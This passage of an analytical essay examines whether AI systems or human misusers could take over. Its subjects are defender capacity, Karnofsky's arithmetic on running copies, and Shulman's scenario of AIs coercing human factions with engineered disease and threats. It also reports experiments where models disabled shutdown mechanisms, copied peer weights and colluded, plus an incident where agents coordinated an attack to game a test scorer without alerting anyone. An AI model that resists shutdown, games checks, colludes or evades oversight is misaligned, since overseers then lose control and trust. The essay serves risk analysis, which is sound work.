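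Other large outages that month had no such link. Microsoft traced the failure of its email and office services on 11 November to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple had problems in the following days. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. Rushed patching therefore explains only part of the cluster: one prominent outage, according to a senior official, and some smaller delays that Grantham-Philips and her colleagues mention without naming.

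One such outage may be enough to make others hesitate. A manager who patches at once risks a failure that everyone will blame on the patch, while the attack they risk by waiting may never come.

### Unwilling or unable

Some of the failures in 2026 happened because defenders chose not to act or were forbidden to. Much of the rest happened because they could not act fast enough. An obvious emergency could quickly change people's minds about whether to act or allow others to, but it could not quickly produce many more trained security engineers.

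Cost is the most familiar reason for not acting. In 2025, Computer Weekly asked a former head of the NCSC whether the biggest threat was that companies were simply unwilling to invest in resilience. He said he was "getting sympathetic to that view", but thought that companies generally try to behave rationally. A company that weighs the price of better security only against its own expected losses may rationally spend too little, because much of the harm from a breach falls on its customers and on other companies.

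Open-source software has a worse version of this problem. Thousands of companies may depend on the same library, and all of them benefit from a patch no matter who pays for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others. The work often falls to volunteer maintainers. Even Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to help defenders, began with up to 25 times as much money for using the model as for donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with the reports.

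The law kept AI from some defenders who wanted it. In June, ENISA was willing to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic had been willing to provide it, but the American order blocked access. Organisations that distrust AI also limit its use in defence when they make an agent wait for a manager's approval.

Open-source flaws were repaired slowly mainly because maintainers lacked the time to do the work. They replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so most of them were paying attention. Incident responders who turned victims away in October also lacked capacity, since they were plainly willing to take paid work.

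But this inability is partly a choice. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, and maintainers could let AI check and install far more of them without human review. They would then fix flaws faster but also break more systems. That might be worthwhile during a serious attack, though few people would accept it in normal times. Defenders could therefore probably patch faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster, and doing it safely would take practice.

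### From cybercrime to an attempt at takeover

Cybercrime is an imperfect guide to how defenders would handle a bid for power, and several of the differences favour the defenders. A criminal can choose the weakest of a million targets, but someone trying to take over a country has to defeat particular ones, including its armed forces and its largest technology companies, which have some of the best AI and can repair their own code. The criminal also needs control only until the victim pays, whereas a would-be ruler has to keep it, so even slow repairs would help the defenders.

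Governments would also tolerate far more disruption to stop a coup than to stop a theft. They might disconnect networks, take over private data centres for defence, or let AI agents act without approval. Much of the unwillingness to accept disruption seen in 2026 would disappear once governments understood what was happening.

Defenders might not recognise a takeover for some time, because its first stage could look like a busy month for ransomware. They would respond under ordinary rules, with a human approving each step. Private responders were already turning victims away in October, when the attackers were not known to be working together. One organised attacker could deliberately use up their capacity and then strike the targets he cared about. Flaws in software that nearly everyone uses might also let him into many defenders' systems at once.

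Defenders learn from cybercrime because they face it every day. The NSA, for example, can test its next PHP patch more carefully. Defenders would get no such practice against a takeover, and plans that nobody has tried under pressure often fail.

The 12 per cent of reported flaws with a patch measures finished repairs to one kind of software, so it is not an estimate of *w*, the fraction of their AI that defenders use against an attack. Still, for the first days of an attack, the record of 2026 makes the weak-defence row of the earlier arithmetic, where *w* is a tenth, look more realistic than the full-defence row. Even with defence that weak, a small group would need a field in which defence takes about ten times the resources of attack, and it would have to keep whatever it had seized as the defenders used more of their AI.

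## Whether adversaries act together

The defender argument also assumes that attackers do not all work together. In the earlier arithmetic, twenty small groups were far more dangerous together than apart. People usually expect human misusers to stay scattered and misaligned AIs to join forces.

### Karnofsky's population of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains why cooperation among AIs would matter so much. He thinks AI could defeat humanity even if it were only about as capable as a person, because whoever built it could run so many copies. Bostrom and others had instead imagined a superintelligence with abilities far beyond any human's.

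He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Once training is over, the same amount of computing could therefore run copies for a total of

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

That is about 300 million years, or 300 million copies working for one year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on each chip, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

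The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes compared with running. If training a human-level system took only 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, the same calculation would give about 160,000 copies running for a year. That is closer to the workforce of a very large company than to that of a large country. A developer could run more copies by using other chips as well.

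Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find a way around human attempts to switch off the servers, for example by recruiting people to rent property and servers for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work.

He also answers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so nobody will be able to overpower the rest. He finds this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about technology. But he thinks it fails if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

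Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate but does not argue for it. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. Without that assumption, one company's 300 million AI copies would face the copies run by its rivals.

### Shulman on bargaining with divided humans

Humans would also have to work together, and the researcher Carl Shulman doubts they would. In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman describes how AIs that had escaped human control could play human factions off against one another.

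An AI that could design a disease to kill most people could deter attacks much like a nuclear power, because a government that wanted to bomb the AI's server farms would have to weigh the lives of its own citizens. The AI could also release a disease that killed slowly and give the remedy only to those who surrendered. It could offer advanced technology to countries that were behind in AI, such as North Korea, in return for workers and factory sites. Each government would know that if it refused, another might accept.

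Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would negotiate better than any human politician, might know leaders' secrets from hacking, and could threaten to assassinate them. He thinks it plausible that human factions, each looking after itself, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity. His example is Cortés's local allies, whom the Spanish subjugated after the Aztec empire fell. Patel added that the East India Company allied with some Indian kingdoms against others.

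The great powers have an interest in not being overthrown by AI, but Shulman expects that a country afraid of falling behind might build robot factories and armies before it knew they were safe. AI could in principle help rivals check that everyone was keeping an agreement, but it can't in his scenario because humans have already lost control of the AIs they would ask.

Most of this bargaining would be just as useful to a human dictator with equally capable AI, but Shulman identifies one advantage an AI would have. An AI whose goals did not require any particular copy to survive could start a war that destroyed nearly everything, as long as a few copies and the means to rebuild industry remained. He calls those means a very extreme technological demand. A human ruler would usually want to survive the war himself.

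### Why copies might cooperate

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they will tend to make the same decision when they have the same information. Different models from one developer also share much of their training. Shared goals would be another reason to cooperate, but only if the goals are about the world rather than the individual copy. Copies that all have the goal of increasing the number of paperclips can advance it by helping each other, but a copy whose goal is a high score on its own task has no such reason to help the others.

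Shulman points out that training constantly creates and ends individual copies of an AI, so any goals that persist through training are unlikely to include much concern for one copy's survival. He also considers the possibility that AIs are disunited, because those about to be replaced might want to act before the rest.

Similarity could produce cooperation even between selfish systems. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays better. But a player who expects a near-copy to make the same choice is in effect choosing between 3 points each and 1 point each. Let *b* be the probability that the other player will switch to defection if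 this one does. Switching then gives an expected

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*,

which is no better than 3 once *b* is at least one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason this way. They had nine models play a one-shot version of the game, told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions for each setting. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching that point somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated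 in 70 per cent of cases at a similarity of 80 per cent, but never at 100.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoffs and seldom the good of both players, so this experiment gives little evidence of loyalty among AIs. It does suggest that many models can cooperate without loyalty if they believe they are alike. That belief may be easy to create, since some models responded to similarity scores that were only random noise.

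Cooperation became much harder in a game with more than two players. A theorem in the same paper suggests why similarity may not be enough for a large population. Assume that every pair of *n* players has the same similarity *b*, and that no player can gain by changing strategy once it allows for similar players changing too. Each player's payoff can still fall short of what the best common strategy would give by up to

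1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹

of the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. At a similarity of 95 per cent, the possible shortfall is 5 per cent for two players but over 99 per cent for 100 players. At 99.9 per cent, it is about 9 per cent for 100 players. This is only a limit on how badly things can go, and large groups may do much better. Exact copies have no shortfall however many there are, but copies with different instructions are not exact copies in this sense.

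### Experiments on protecting other models

Other researchers have tested whether models protect each other when nobody asks them to. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models office tasks at a fictional company. A model might have to grade another model's work, or move files off a server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down. The model could also learn how well the two had worked together in the past.

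All eight models sometimes protected another AI model. They raised its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they thought someone was watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the other model had been a good partner. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal. The models even gave some protection to uncooperative partners.

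A follow-up study, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, makes it less likely that this behavior reflects solidarity among AIs. It repeated parts of the experiment with five of the models and found the same tendency, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. For four models, the researchers then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. They may be reluctant to harm any colleague, or may be acting out a familiar kind of story. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team did not know the cause.

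Whatever the cause, defenders would have a problem if they used one AI to decide whether another should be switched off. But bending the rules to keep another model running is still far from joining a rebellion, and models may not carry out even smaller plots. *COLOSSEUM* (2026), a framework for detecting collusion among AI agents, found that most models tended to collude when they had a secret channel. However, agents often agreed on a plan in writing and then did not follow it.

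### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence from outside such staged tests. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

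The agents divided up the work. One gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Agents with little computing budget left took on experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might help the rest. An agent with a very large budget left also agreed to do this, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

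Some agents also interfered with one another by ignoring requests to wait or overwriting shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them began using cryptographic keys to prove who they were.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, but believed that an automated scorer would reject those answers for cheating. Early accounts had wrongly suggested that the agents wanted the answers themselves. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 expressed an interest in information about the scorer, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI classified the agents' interests, and the investigators did not check its classifications in detail.

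The agents therefore had a practical reason to cooperate, since one good trick would have helped them all. This motive is much narrower than a shared wish to take power. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident does not show whether models from rival companies would cooperate.

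No agent told a human about the attack, which is the most worrying finding for defenders. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one decided not to take part, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting anyone. Some said that reporting was not their task, or saw no easy way to do it. Defenders cannot rely on loyal copies of models like these to expose disloyal ones unless developers train the models to report and give them a channel for doing so.

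In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She fears that a future group of agents could hide inside an AI company and recruit each new model as it arrived. This part of her fear has some basis, since the July agents did hand work on to successors, but they passed on methods for beating a test. To recruit a more capable model into a takeover, agents would have to persuade it to adopt an aim it might not share.

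### Why human conspiracies are hard

Human misusers have more trouble cooperating than misaligned AIs would. A religious sect that wants the world to end and a criminal gang that wants money have little reason to work together. Each group must also worry that a recruit is an informer or that a member will expose it. Criminals do trade tools and stolen passwords, so a discovery by one group can help many others, but buying a tool does not commit the buyer to a common plan.

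Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it can be to organise even one group. The sect had a lot of money, trained scientists, and thousands of followers. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building, but used a vaccine strain that was harmless to people. It released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Police raided its premises two days later.

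Aum failed even though its followers obeyed one leader, Shoko Asahara, and shared his beliefs. Its biologists could not make a working weapon, and its efforts to control its members drew attention. Shortly before the subway attack, followers kidnapped the brother of a woman who had fled the sect, and he died in captivity. The investigation led the police toward the sect, which attacked the subway partly to disrupt the raids it expected.

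AI could have helped with both problems. A capable model could have told the biologists that their strain was harmless, and if AI had done more of the planning and research, fewer people would have known enough to betray the sect. The sect would still have needed people to grow the bacteria and build the sprayer, and buying the materials could have alerted the police.

### One commander and many copies

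Anyone who controls enough chips can have a coordinated workforce without recruiting people. Karnofsky assumes that each copy of an AI needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ at its peak, so it could run up to ten copies. A cell that rented 100 of these chips would have up to 1,000 workers, while a developer with a million chips would have up to ten million. Real chips run well below their peak, but this affects both sides equally.

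The copies would not quarrel over ideology, ask for a share of the proceeds or go to the police. That would let a plotter stage a coup without human accomplices, and it would also help misusers who hold no position in government. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may adopt autonomous collectives of offensive agents.

Even a united cell would have only 1,000 copies against the defenders' millions, so it would still need a field in which attacking takes very few resources.

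The commander would also have to keep the copies under control. OpenAI instructed its agents to use only one method, and many of them spent days looking for ways round this. If a terrorist's agents behaved like that, they might attack a well-guarded company for reasons of their own and expose him. The police could also stop the whole operation by arresting him, unless he had told the agents to carry on without him.

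Even without AI, states can use laws, taxes, armies and chains of command to make large numbers of people work towards one aim. North Korea's government, for example, uses its intelligence services to steal money around the world. A state could add millions of AI copies to an organisation that already works. Its rivals would still oppose it, but Shulman's account of bargaining suggests it might be able to buy some of them off.

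### Which copies are on the same side

The defender argument's description of misusers as scattered therefore applies mainly to people who control few AI copies. A dictator or the head of an AI company could control a population of copies as large and as united as the one Karnofsky describes. Conversely, a misaligned agent that escaped onto a few rented servers would start out no stronger than a terrorist cell with the same hardware.

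Misaligned AI still has an advantage that most humans lack, because its copies could be on the same side even when they work for different people. Suppose a developer runs ten million copies of a model, and its largest customer uses 500,000 of them. If the model is aligned with its users, that customer commands only those 500,000, and many of the other copies work for people who would oppose him. If the model is misaligned and every copy has the same goal for the world, all ten million might act together, including those used by the police and the army.

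A human could get the same result only by planting a hidden loyalty in the model. Models from different developers would be harder for either a human or an AI to unite. Misaligned AIs with different goals would have to negotiate, as human factions do, and experiments so far provide little evidence of how well they would do it.
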